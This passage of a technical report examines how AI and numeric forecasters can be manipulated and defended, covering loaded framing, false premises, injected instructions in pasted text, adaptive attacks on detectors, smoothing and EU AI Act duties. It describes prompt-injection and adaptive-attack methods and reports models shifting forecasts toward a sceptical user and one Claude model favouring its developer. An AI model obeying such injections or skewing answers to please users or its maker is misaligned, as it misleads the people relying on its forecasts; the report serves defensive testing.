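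The average profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, so at least one of Mistral's 14 probabilities typically had to change by about 20 percentage points. The Brier scores were much closer together, between 0.197 and 0.216, although the more consistent models were usually also more accurate. Consistency distinguished 101 of the 105 pairs of models, while the Brier score distinguished only 32. A buyer could therefore rank models by consistency with far fewer test questions than it would need to rank them by accuracy, though the two rankings measure different things.

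Asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one query removed almost all of the inconsistency. Customers usually ask one question at a time, so a provider that tests with grouped questions will see less inconsistency than its customers do. Averaging five runs helped only a little, because 95 per cent of the answers were identical in every run.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, looked at whether models' answers fit together when an event depends on something uncertain. For the reactor, the rule would be

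$$F(A)=F(B)\,F(A\text{ given }B)+F(\text{not }B)\,F(A\text{ given not }B),$$

where $B$ is the regulator's approval. If the model gives approval a probability of 0.8, a restart 0.7 with approval and 0.05 without it, its direct answer should be 0.57.

Potash gave seven models short records, such as an inspection log, from which the correct probability could be calculated. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, direct answers differed by less than 2 percentage points on average from the probabilities implied by the same model's answers to the component questions. The gaps were larger for some other models, especially on questions that combined several uncertain claims described only in words. On these questions, the average gap for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 was equivalent to 15 to 20 points for a probability near one half.

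To find out whether the gaps were just noise, Potash asked some questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, and rewording changed their gaps by about the same amount. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, so averaging over several wordings would shrink them, but Gemini's scattered around other values, so some inconsistency would remain after averaging. In every model, answers with large gaps were less accurate, partly because two estimates that far apart can't both be close to the truth. A provider could use large gaps to pick out forecasts for a person to review.

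In these studies, the models relied on information supplied in the prompt or learned in training. A model that searches the news may retrieve different articles for each wording, which can also make its forecasts inconsistent. A tester can separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the articles by saving those retrieved for the original question and supplying them with each new wording.

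### When the person asking wants a particular answer

The retailer has no reason to mislead itself, but a broker who wants to sell it power contracts for March might cite the forecaster's answer to the reactor question. The broker would control the question's wording and would gain if the retailer believed the reactor will stay shut.

Few published experiments measure how far someone like the broker could move a probability. *The Corroboration Illusion* mentions a recent survey of language-model forecasting agents that has no section on adversarial robustness. Some of the evidence below therefore comes from related tasks.

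#### Loaded framing

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *CheatBench*, a set of tests for misbehaviour in AI agents. They asked models seven forecasting questions, such as whether regulators will approve a treatment that halts Alzheimer's disease by 2040. Some versions began with the user claiming to work in the field and saying they expected the event or doubted it. Each model answered each version 100 times.

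The researchers divided each shift by the room available. If the average answer is $B$ per cent without the extra line, $U$ after a believer's line and $D$ after a sceptic's, the two shifts are

$$\frac{U-B}{100-B}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{B-D}{B}.$$

Forecasts from Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini moved 1 to 7 per cent of the way towards a believer's view, but 22 to 34 per cent of the way towards a sceptic's. If the same shift occurred on the reactor question, a sceptical line from the broker would lower a forecast of 60 per cent to between 40 and 47 per cent. Forecasts from DeepSeek's model moved about half of the way in either direction.

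Phan and colleagues chose these seven questions because the answers had moved in both directions in earlier trials, so answers to a typical question would probably move less. Some movement may also be reasonable, since an expert's opinion is weak evidence about the event. A useful control is a line in which the user claims the same job but gives no opinion.

Mentioning a financial interest can also change the answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for the chance that the "AI bubble" would burst within five years, after the user mentioned a possible investment in an AI company. Claude Opus 4.7's answer was 6.5 percentage points lower when the company was Anthropic, its developer, than when it was one of five others. The two GPT models showed no such bias on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer was about 1 point higher for Google. The size of the effect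 depended on the wording. For Claude Opus 4.8, it ranged from 1 to 5 points across three paraphrases, so a test with a single wording could easily give a misleading estimate.

The opposite interest is also worth testing. When Phan and colleagues tried the bubble question with a user who planned to bet against the company, every model's estimate also fell, so agreement with the user can't explain both falls.

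Wording can affect a decision even when the probability stays the same. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) describes the same odds to models as either a chance of gain or a chance of loss and asks for a recommendation. The wording often changed how strongly the models recommended an option but seldom reversed the advice. Converting the odds to one standard format reduced this effect more than telling the models to ignore the framing. If the retailer passes its forecasts to another model for buying advice, it should convert them to that format first.

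#### False premises

The broker might ask, "Now that inspectors have found new cracks, will the reactor be running before 1 March?" when there are no new cracks. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, built questions like this from about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. Reasoning models failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of the false claims. Stronger wording raised the failure rate, to 37 to 70 per cent when the user demanded an article with citations supporting the claim.

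Current forecasters may do better, because a forecasting question is closer to the milder wordings and the models tested were from 2025 or earlier. But last week's inspection is harder for a model to check than an established scientific fact. A test should record both the change in probability and whether the written explanation corrects the premise, because a forecaster whose explanation treats the cracks as real but whose probability barely changes has a different problem from one whose probability drops from 0.6 to 0.2.

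#### Irrelevant numbers

Andrews and Sarkar added short notes from the user to the stock questions they gave GPT-OSS-120B. One said the user's phone battery was at 70 per cent. Another said the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70 per cent. Most of the notes made the answers less consistent, some by a factor of about ten, and the note about the gut feeling was among the worst.

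The likely reason is anchoring, in which an estimate drifts towards a number the person or model has just seen. The same note accompanied every question, and if the answers to a question and its opposite both drift towards 70 per cent, they will add up to more than 100 per cent. The published results give the loss of consistency but not how far each forecast moved.

Research on anchoring in language models has produced mixed results. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites a comparison of 11 models in which larger and reasoning models were less susceptible to anchoring, and notes that tests on numerical probabilities are rarer. According to *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), earlier experiments found that models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. This is a concern for forecasting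 because low confidence is often appropriate there.

#### Instructions in pasted text

Many forecasting models accept background text with a question. The broker could paste in a genuine regulator's notice with a hidden sentence instructing the model to answer 5 per cent. The closest published measurements of this kind of attack come from models that mark written work, which also take a long text and output a number.

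*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) found that an inserted instruction to give full marks raised essay scores by 2 to 16 points out of 27, with an average increase of 6.43. The grading prompt had no protection against such instructions. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) found that prompt injection clearly affected the ratings of most models it tested but had no effect on some others, so a provider can't assume that its own model behaves like the average.

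*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) counts how many low-scoring papers score higher after the injection and how many reach the acceptance threshold. A forecasting test can use the same two counts, with a noise floor for each. The tester should also try two more versions of the notice, one with a harmless sentence of the same length and one with an order to answer 95 per cent. If the forecast follows the order in both directions, the notice itself isn't the cause.

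### Searching for the worst wording

A handful of paraphrases will probably miss the most damaging one. When Fluri and colleagues looked for chess positions that a strong program evaluated inconsistently, a search that kept modifying the worst cases found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. A tester can do much the same with questions:

1. Have a language model write 100 versions of the question.
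2. Remove any that change its meaning.
3. Put the rest to the forecaster and keep the ten that move the answer furthest in the attacker's direction.
4. Have the language model write variations on those ten, and repeat.
5. Ask the final few again, many times each, and report only these new answers.

The last step corrects for luck. The noise floor of 0.06 in *The Corroboration Illusion* corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.05 for a single run. With that much noise, the highest of the answers to 100 equally good paraphrases would be about 0.13 above the average answer even if the wording had no effect.

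Versions with a different meaning can be hard to remove. A reactor can restart some time before it is connected to the grid, so "Will the reactor restart before 1 March?" and "Will the reactor be supplying power before 1 March?" can have different answers. Paleka and colleagues used a second language model to reject sets of questions that didn't have the intended logical relationship. It helps to ask that model for an outcome that would make the answer to one version yes and the other no. A person should still read the few versions that end up in the results, since a search for large shifts in the forecast will tend to pick out any changes of meaning that the model missed.

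For a loaded question, the tester must also decide whether the added words contain real evidence. A sentence about the user's phone battery clearly doesn't, but one about cracks in the reactor would justify a lower forecast if it were true. In the second case, the model's mistake is failing to check the claim.

### Consistent and still wrong

A forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example, a forecaster that is certain every share price will rise by exactly 150 per cent. Its probabilities are consistent, so a bettor could make a fortune from it only by knowing something about shares.

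An attack can also change a forecast without making it inconsistent. Suppose the forecaster gives the reactor a 0.3 chance of restarting in time and a 0.7 chance of staying shut. If a false article moves these answers to 0.8 and 0.2, they still add up to 1, so the arbitrage profit stays at zero. The tester would see the shift of 50 percentage points only by comparing the new answers with the clean forecast.

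## Testing defences

A provider that finds that an attack can change its forecasts will probably add a defence, such as a filter on incoming data or extra training for the model. Repeating the original attack isn't enough to test the defence, because an attacker who learns of it will change the attack. If a lender's forecasting service rejects any month of sales more than 30 per cent above the previous one, a loan applicant who knows this can inflate a month's sales to 29 per cent above the previous month's. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack.

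From the mid-2010s, image recognition researchers published one defence after another against altered pictures without such tests, often at leading conferences, and others kept breaking them with variants of simple, known attacks. Some defences had only caused gradient masking, so the original tests missed weaknesses that remained.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 recent defences for language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero. Each of the news filters and source lists for language-model forecasters also failed against at least one adapted attack.

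For a numeric forecaster, adapting an attack often means adding one condition to the search for the most harmful change:

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\ \text{shift}(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(x+\delta)\le\tau,$$

where $\mathcal S$ is the perturbation budget, $D$ is the detector's suspicion score and $\tau$ is the score that sets off an alarm. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker averages over many of them.

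### Detecting altered inputs

Ma and colleagues attacked TimeGPT and TimesFM 2.0 to test a detector that anyone can put in front of a forecasting service. It needs no access to the model's parameters, only a model that accepts windows of different lengths. In one version, the detector

1. splits a 480-hour window into its odd-numbered and even-numbered hours;
2. gets a forecast from each half;
3. calculates the correlation between the two forecasts;
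4. flags the window if the correlation is below a threshold, which it sets so that about 1 per cent of clean windows fall below it.

The reasoning is that an attacker tailors the changes to the full window, so they should affect its two halves differently. The table shows how often the detector flagged clean windows and how often it missed the black-box attack DGA. The TimeGPT ranges cover three ways of splitting the window. Time-LLM is a forecaster adapted from an existing language model.

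| Dataset | TimeGPT: false alarms | TimeGPT: missed | TimesFM: false alarms | TimesFM: missed | Time-LLM: false alarms | Time-LLM: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 (transformers) | 0–4.5% | 0–3.0% | 2.9% | 1.9% | 7.2% | 8.7% |
| Northern Illinois demand | 0.7–5.2% | 0.7–4.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Romanian consumption | 0% | 3.7–7.3% | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The detector also caught 99 per cent of white-box PGD attacks on TimesFM. But the tests were small. TimeGPT's false-alarm rates were measured on 66 to 134 clean windows per dataset, so one window can change a rate by up to 1.5 percentage points.

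None of these attacks took the detector into account. Ma and colleagues call one test adaptive, but its attack only changed fewer values (40 per cent) and didn't search for changes that leave the two forecasts in agreement. The detector missed just 1 per cent of these attacks. They also argue that an attacker can't predict how the service will split the window. However, the service always uses the same split, and an attacker could look for changes that work under most of the likely ones.

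An adaptive attacker could exploit the fact that correlation compares the shapes of the two forecasts and ignores their levels. If an attack lowers both forecasts by 5 MWh, their correlation stays the same. The cold-storage company wants this kind of change, and could attempt it by lowering its readings in pairs of neighbouring hours, so that each half of the window contains 12 of the 24 false values. Ma and colleagues got good results with two distance measures in place of correlation, but those would also miss an attack that moved both forecasts equally.

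#### Detecting, repairing and auditing

Shi and colleagues built a more elaborate system around TimesFM 2.5 and Time-LLM. Six small models each examine one kind of evidence, such as the time of day or the shape of the forecast. For some of this evidence, the forecaster predicts the later part of the window from the earlier part, and the service can check that prediction immediately. A coordinator combines the six outputs and accepts or rejects the window.

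The best coordinator caught 96.2 per cent of attacks and rejected 2.2 per cent of clean windows. Across all the tests, the system's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, ranged from 0.78 to 1.00. The lower scores are less impressive than they look, because half the windows in the test on individual electricity customers were attacks, so a detector that rejected everything would have scored 0.67. The TimesFM version scored 0.79 in that test against DGA. TimeGPT's built-in anomaly detection did not score above 0.32 on any dataset.

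Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works but not its exact settings. Their experiments don't test the defence against such an attacker, because they used DGA and GenIAS, a generator of realistic anomalies, without adapting either to the defence. The detector had also trained on labelled examples of both attacks. A third attack that the detector hadn't trained on would have been a harder test. So would smaller changes to the inputs, which DGA altered far more than the cold-storage company could.

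The system tries to repair each window it rejects. It finds a similar clean window from the same customer's history and uses that to set how much rapid fluctuation to smooth out. Against DGA, this removed about 35 per cent of the distortion, measured by squared error, from the two regional datasets, but brought TimesFM's forecasts only 9 to 10 per cent closer to the clean ones. The repairs made 2.1 per cent of forecasts worse, rising to 9.7 per cent during rare events. An attacker who knew about the smoothing would use slow changes, such as slightly lowering the total throughout each evening.

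The auditing part is a language-model agent that reads device logs for signs of a break-in. It must cite a log entry for every alarm, and the system discards alarms whose citations don't match the log. In a simulated power grid, the agent found 14 of 18 attacks and raised 5 false alarms in 30 days. The agent could help investigators after a break-in to a control system, but a business that under-reports its own consumption may leave nothing unusual in the logs.

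### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacked inputs to the training data, paired with the correct outcomes, so the model learns to forecast well despite the changes. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tried this on SpaceTime, a state-space model that keeps a running summary of the series and updates it with each new value.

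The attacker knew both the model and the detector, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs a window and treats a poor reconstruction as suspicious. The attack followed the gradient in small steps and stopped before the detector would raise an alarm. The table shows mean absolute errors before and after adversarial training. The last column gives the error from a second attack, which didn't use the forecaster.

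| Dataset | Before: clean | Before: attacked | After: clean | After: attacked | Before: attack without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0692 | 0.0127 | 0.0655 | 0.2607 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 12.06 | 7.35 | 10.10 | 12.43 |
| US births | 379.1 | 380.3 | 366.1 | 367.2 | 922.4 |

On the traffic data, adversarial training reduced the error under attack by 5 per cent but raised the error on clean data by 6 per cent. On the river flow data, the attack added 1.44 to the error before training and 2.75 afterwards, so the trained model did better under attack only because its clean forecasts had improved so much. Anand and Pappas attribute a similar improvement on electricity data to less overfitting. Giving a second copy of the model the same amount of extra training on clean data would show how much the attacked examples contributed.

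The second attack multiplies the whole input window by a constant. If the forecast rises and falls in proportion to the input, and the clean forecast is close to the true outcome $y$, Anand and Pappas' formula simplifies to

$$\text{multiplier}=1\pm\frac{\tau-m}{\lVert y\rVert},$$

where $\tau$ is the forecast error that sets off an alarm and $m$ is a safety margin. For a one-hour forecast with an outcome of 50 MWh, an alarm at 6 MWh and a margin of 1 MWh, the attacker would multiply every reading by 0.9 or 1.1.

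This attack caused almost four times as much error on the traffic data as the gradient attack did. It was tested against a different alarm, based on forecast error, but the gradient attack produced about the same error under either alarm. The gradient attack also barely changed the births forecasts, although the second attack shows that much larger changes could have escaped the alarm. The training therefore relied on examples from a weak attack, and Anand and Pappas report results for the stronger one only on the model without this training. The stronger attack worked well without any knowledge of the forecaster, but the attacker did need the alarm threshold, the true outcome or a good estimate of it, and control of the entire window, which the cold-storage company doesn't have.

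A developer can edit a model instead of retraining it. Achar (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Foundation Models via Causal Tracing*, located the layer of TimesFM 2.5 where an attack took effect and changed that layer's weights to restore the clean forecast. On four electricity series, this cut the squared error under PGD by factors of 96 to 860. A provider considering such an edit should run PGD again on the edited model, since an attacker with the new parameters would do the same.

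### Randomised smoothing

Detectors and adversarial training offer no guarantee against an attack that nobody has tried. Randomised smoothing does, at least for small changes. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, adapted it from image recognition to DeepAR, the Amazon forecaster that draws random paths. Their smoothed forecaster

1. copies the input window many times;
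2. multiplies each reading in each copy by 1 plus a random number, with standard deviation $\sigma$;
3. draws a forecast from each noisy copy;
4. reports the spread of all these forecasts.

#### How noise limits an attack

The noisy copies form a cloud around the original window. An attacker who changes the window moves the centre of the cloud, but if the change is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The model treats a noisy window the same way whichever cloud it came from, so the difference between the clouds limits how much the forecasts can differ.

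Let $G(r)$ be the probability that the smoothed forecast is at most $r$, and $G'(r)$ the same probability after the attack. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve and $\|\delta\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared relative changes, then

$$\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(G(r))-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Big)\ \le\ G'(r)\ \le\ \Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(G(r))+\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Big).$$

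Suppose the cold-storage company lowers 24 of the retailer's totals by 2 per cent each, so that $\|\delta\|=0.02\sqrt{24}\approx0.1$. With $\sigma=0.5$, the ratio $\|\delta\|/\sigma$ is 0.2. If the clean forecast gave demand a 90 per cent chance of being below 55 MWh, the attacked forecast must still give it at least an 86 per cent chance. With $\sigma=0.1$, the guaranteed minimum would be only about 61 per cent.

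Yoon and colleagues use the inequality to bound how far the forecast's quantiles can move on average. When the smoothed forecast follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, no quantile can move by more than $s\|\delta\|/\sigma$. If $s$ is 5 MWh and $\sigma$ is 0.5, the company can't move any quantile by more than about 1 MWh. That is roughly the retailer's threshold, but achieving it requires random errors of 50 per cent in every reading.

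#### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits how much the forecast changes but doesn't ensure that the original forecast was accurate. It assumes an unlimited number of noisy copies, so a provider that uses 100 has to allow for sampling error. It also doesn't cover poisoned training data.

The extra computation smoothing needs depends on the forecaster. DeepAR already draws many random paths, so smoothing only requires a different noisy copy of the input for each path. A service that always returns the same forecast for the same input would have to run the model perhaps 100 times per query. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time required the method's main weakness.

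Noise also makes ordinary forecasts worse. The table shows DeepAR's relative error when forecasting one hour ahead, with the attack budget measured by $\|\delta\|$. Yoon and colleagues used noise with $\sigma=0.5$ for traffic and $0.1$ for electricity. They also tried adding noise to the training data instead, but that method has no guarantee.

| Data and method | No attack | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.4 | Budget 1.0 |
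|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, no defence | 0.146 | 0.220 | 0.342 | 0.561 |
| Traffic, smoothing | 0.196 | 0.240 | 0.321 | 0.489 |
| Traffic, noisy training | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.265 | 0.548 |
| Electricity, no defence | 0.071 | 0.165 | 0.320 | 0.555 |
| Electricity, smoothing | 0.066 | 0.164 | 0.320 | 0.558 |
| Electricity, noisy training | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.165 | 0.402 |

Smoothing raised the clean error on the traffic data by a third and helped only against large attacks. At a budget of 0.2, twice what the cold-storage company can manage, the smoothed forecasts were still worse than the undefended ones. On the electricity data, the weaker noise gave almost no protection against attacks. Noisy training did much better at these smaller budgets and reduced accuracy little or not at all. For the retailer, noisy training looks more useful than smoothing, even though only smoothing comes with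 a guarantee.

Liu, Park and colleagues' guarantee for groups of related series also needs too much noise. Later certified work on time series includes *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024), but it guarantees that a classifier's label won't change. There appears to be no newer certified method for forecasts.

### Query limits and rounded forecasts

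A provider can also make attacks harder to compute by limiting calls. The retailer needs only one call a day. With a limit of 20 a day, an attacker would need 17 days to make the 337 calls for one gradient estimate, and by then every reading in the original window would be out of date. TimeGPT's $99 plan, by contrast, allows enough calls for 29 estimates a month.

An attacker can get around a query limit by opening several accounts or by using an attack that needs very few queries. DGA uses two, and an attack computed on a public model and then applied to the private one may need none. A tester should therefore include both of these attacks.

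Some services that classify images look for attackers by comparing each new query with stored ones. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) explains that if the new query is too similar to a stored one, the service rejects it or bans the account. One such defence, Blacklight, cut the success rate of some leading attacks to zero. But later attackers learned to vary the size of their changes so that their queries looked less alike, according to *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024).

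Legitimate queries can also look alike. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera. The problem is worse in forecasting, because the retailer's windows on successive days share 312 of their 336 readings. Checking that the shared readings agree would suit a forecasting service better than looking for similar queries.

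If the service rounds its forecasts to whole megawatt-hours, an attacker who changes one reading slightly will usually see no difference. But the attacker can make larger test changes, or start from an input whose forecast is just below a rounding boundary, where even a tiny increase shows. Rounding makes little difference to the retailer if it buys whole megawatt-hours anyway, but it does not protect against an attack computed on another model.

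*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) tests a defence that distorts a classifier's confidence scores in a consistent direction, so that attackers can't remove the distortion by averaging repeated queries. The defence withstood adaptive attacks better than two earlier ones. A forecasting service can't easily use it, because it would have to distort the forecasts its customers pay for.

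### Falling back to a simple model

A provider can run a simple forecaster alongside the main one and return the simple forecast whenever the two differ by more than a set amount, $\tau$. The simple forecaster might average the readings for the same hour over the past 14 days. If $b$ is its clean forecast and $b'$ its attacked one, the change in what the customer receives can never exceed

$$2\tau+|b'-b|,$$

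because the service always returns something within $\tau$ of the simple forecast, both before and after the attack.

With its 24 altered hours, the cold-storage company could lower all 14 evening readings by 1 MWh, which would lower the simple forecast by 1 MWh. If $\tau$ is 5 MWh, the forecast the retailer receives can't move by more than 11 MWh. This limit holds for any main model and doesn't require random noise. It would prevent errors like the 380 MWh implied by the attack on the first version of TimesFM, but it wouldn't prevent the company's 1 MWh shift, which is well within the allowed difference.

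The choice of simple model affects how easily an attacker can manipulate the forecast. Shi and colleagues' system falls back to a persistence forecast, which carries recent values forward. If it repeats only the latest reading, an attacker needs to alter just that one, whereas the average of 14 evenings is harder to change.

An adaptive attacker might also try to trigger the fallback. Before a public holiday, the main model may correctly forecast low demand while the 14-day average suggests an ordinary evening. An attacker who pushed the two slightly further apart would make the service discard the better forecast. A tester should therefore try to trigger the fallback as well as avoid it, and should record how often it is triggered on clean data and how accurate it is when that happens.

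### The cost of false alarms

Even a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would raise 1,000 false alarms a day at a service that receives 100,000 legitimate queries daily. If checking each one took five minutes, the provider would need more than ten people working full time. If there were also ten attacks a day and the detector caught them all, only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

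Actual false-alarm rates may be higher than the provider intends. Ma and colleagues aimed for about 1 per cent, but their worst result was 7.2 per cent, which would mean 7,200 false alarms a day on 100,000 clean inputs. Making a detector less sensitive reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. In one test on TimesFM, raising the intended false-alarm rate from 1 to 3 per cent cut missed attacks from 8.7 to 2.9 per cent, but the actual false-alarm rate rose from 1.9 to 5.8 per cent.

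A provider that checks 100,000 clean windows a day and can investigate only ten false alarms needs a false-alarm rate of no more than 0.01 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector meets this limit, the provider would have to test about 30,000 independent clean windows without an alarm. Instead of investigating alarms, it could respond to them automatically, for example by returning the simple forecast, but then each false alarm may give an honest customer a worse forecast.

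False alarms are much less of a burden for a single buyer. The electricity retailer sends one query a day, so a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would give it three or four a year. It could run Ma and colleagues' detector itself by buying two extra forecasts a day, and it can check the individual meter readings when an alarm goes off.

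## What providers should document

The electricity retailer can run a detector on its own queries, but it depends on its provider to publish which attacks it has tested and how far they moved the forecasts. The makers of the best-known numeric forecasters publish a lot about accuracy but almost nothing about tampering.

### Current documentation

The table compares the public documentation of three numeric forecasters with what a cautious buyer might look for. The TimeGPT column comes from Nixtla's *TimeGPT FAQ* as of 22 November 2026, and the Chronos column from Amazon's online model description, *Chronos-2*, as of 22 August. The TimesFM column combines Google Research's online model description, *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)* (28 August), with Google Cloud's instructions for using TimesFM in BigQuery, *The AI.FORECAST function* (31 October).

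| Information | TimeGPT | Chronos-2 | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | General areas, such as finance and retail | Named collections and synthetic series | Named collections and synthetic series |
| Limits on inputs | No missing values or irregular timestamps | At most 8,192 past values | At most 15,360 past values (version 2.5) or 2,048 (version 3.0) |
| Same forecast for the same input? | Yes | No information | No information |
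| Known weaknesses | Less accurate at long horizons | None given | None given |
| Threat model | None | None | None |
| Attack tests | None | None | None |

These companies may have run attack tests without publishing the results. But Nixtla's *TimeGPT-2.1*, an entry in Microsoft's model catalogue, describes the newer version as suited to "mission-critical workloads" in fields such as energy and finance, and lists no limitations. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) announced Google's latest model with results from three benchmarks, all of which measure forecasting performance on ordinary data. Nixtla advises customers to keep API keys secret and send requests from a trusted server, which helps keep strangers out of the retailer's account but doesn't stop a customer from lowering a meter reading.

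Some details that providers already publish are useful to testers. TimeGPT can forecast from a single past value and BigQuery's TimesFM from three, so in a very short series, whoever controls one reading controls much of the input. Chronos-2 can use related series to help forecast one another, so an attacker might be able to change the forecast for one series by altering another. The training data for TimesFM 3.0 include Wikimedia page views up to November 2023 and popular Google searches up to the end of 2022. Outsiders can add to both counts, so they could poison training data this way, but the cut-off dates mean it is too late to affect this version.

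Published descriptions of language-model forecasters can leave similar gaps. For example, a buyer can't tell from Alur and colleagues' description of the AIA Forecaster whether a new website would count as one of its "high-quality news sources".

### Model cards and ISO/IEC 24029

Providers can report on robustness in a model card, a format that Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2019. Model cards are short documents that describe what a model is for, how its developers tested it and where it does badly. The Chronos-2 and TimesFM descriptions are model cards of a kind, though neither has a section on limitations, where a robustness statement would fit.

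AI companies now publish longer system cards with their large language models. These cover the whole product, including its safeguards, and often report attack tests. They can help a provider choose a model for its forecaster, but a chatbot's resistance to harmful requests is a poor predictor of how a forecaster will treat a false report about a reactor.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series of standards on neural-network robustness has more to offer on method. Part 1, from ISO (2021), the International Organization for Standardization, is an overview of existing tests. Part 2, from ISO (2023), covers formal methods, which try to prove that a network has a certain property. For the retailer, the property might be

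$$f(x)-f(x-\delta)<1\ \text{MWh}\quad\text{for every reduction }\delta\text{ within the budget.}$$

The outcome is a proof, a counterexample (a set of false readings that lowers the forecast by 1 MWh or more) or no answer. A proof would be far stronger evidence than a failed attack. However, ISO acknowledges that these methods can struggle with large networks, and Chronos-2 has 120 million parameters. Most such proofs also apply only to changes to one particular input, so the retailer would need a new proof for the new window it sends each day.

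Part 3 covers statistical tests, which suit forecasting services better. ISO closed voting on it on 28 April 2026, but it still appears to be a draft. The version from ISO (2025) requires a developer to describe the conditions in which the system will operate, choose the changes it should withstand, and set a pass mark before testing. The developer must justify these choices in writing, test the changes separately and in meaningful combinations, and repeat the assessment while the system is in use. Setting the pass mark first matters because a provider that has already seen the results can choose one that its model meets.

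The draft gives much less advice on attacks. It recommends measuring the share of inputs that a network misclassifies when an attacker can change them by a fixed amount. For forecasts, a tester would instead have to count how many shift by more than a chosen threshold.

Two other methods in the draft could mislead a forecasting provider. One measures robustness by the drop in accuracy, so it would miss the planted articles that steered stock forecasts without changing their overall accuracy. The other treats confident outputs as a sign of robustness, but a fabricated article can itself lead a forecaster to answer 97 per cent.

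### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will make some robustness documentation compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 15* requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned data or models, adversarial examples, and attacks on confidentiality. The Article sets no numerical standards, but it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

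*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. One difficulty for forecasting is that Article 15 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. A loan applicant who inflates its own sales history is authorised to supply that data, and someone who publishes false news on a website doesn't access the forecaster at all. The broader duty to resist adversarial examples might cover either case, but the wording is unclear.

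Article 13 of the Act requires the provider to give instructions to the organisation that uses the system. These must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and the user can expect, and any known circumstances that could affect it. Annex IV lists the technical documentation that the provider must keep for the authorities, including its test procedures, its measures of robustness, and dated and signed test reports. The retailer would therefore receive a summary of the evidence that a regulator could see.

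Neither text specifies which attacks to test. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from a German research institute, includes a yes-or-no item on whether the provider has recorded robustness tests under "difficult or imperfect conditions". A provider that had only added random noise to its data could answer yes.

#### Which forecasts count as high-risk

Classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do, so the same model can be high-risk in one use and not in another.

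| Forecast | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, for buying electricity | No | The purpose is commercial |
| Demand, for preventing blackouts | Possibly | It may be a safety component of the electricity supply |
| A person's income, for deciding on a loan | Yes | It assesses a person's creditworthiness |
| A company's revenue, for deciding on a loan | No | The credit rule covers people, not companies |
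| Blood sugar, inside an insulin pump | Yes | It affects the safety of a medical device |

The second case is the least certain. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Its preamble excludes systems that only improve performance or efficiency. A forecast that helps a grid operator save fuel would probably fall outside the definition, but one that determines whether enough power stations are running might fall inside it, since a large error could cut off power to a hospital.

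#### Later deadlines and missing standards

The amendment postponed the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system on the market before its deadline is exempt from these rules until its design changes significantly. Replacing the forecasting model would probably count as such a change, so a provider that updates its model every year could not rely on the exemption for long.

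The delay happened mainly because the harmonised standards weren't ready, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. ISO wrote Part 2 of its series with the European committee responsible for AI standards, but the presumption applies only once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal.

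Providers can also use the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, to show compliance with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. They would still need separate evidence of robustness.

### A one-page robustness statement

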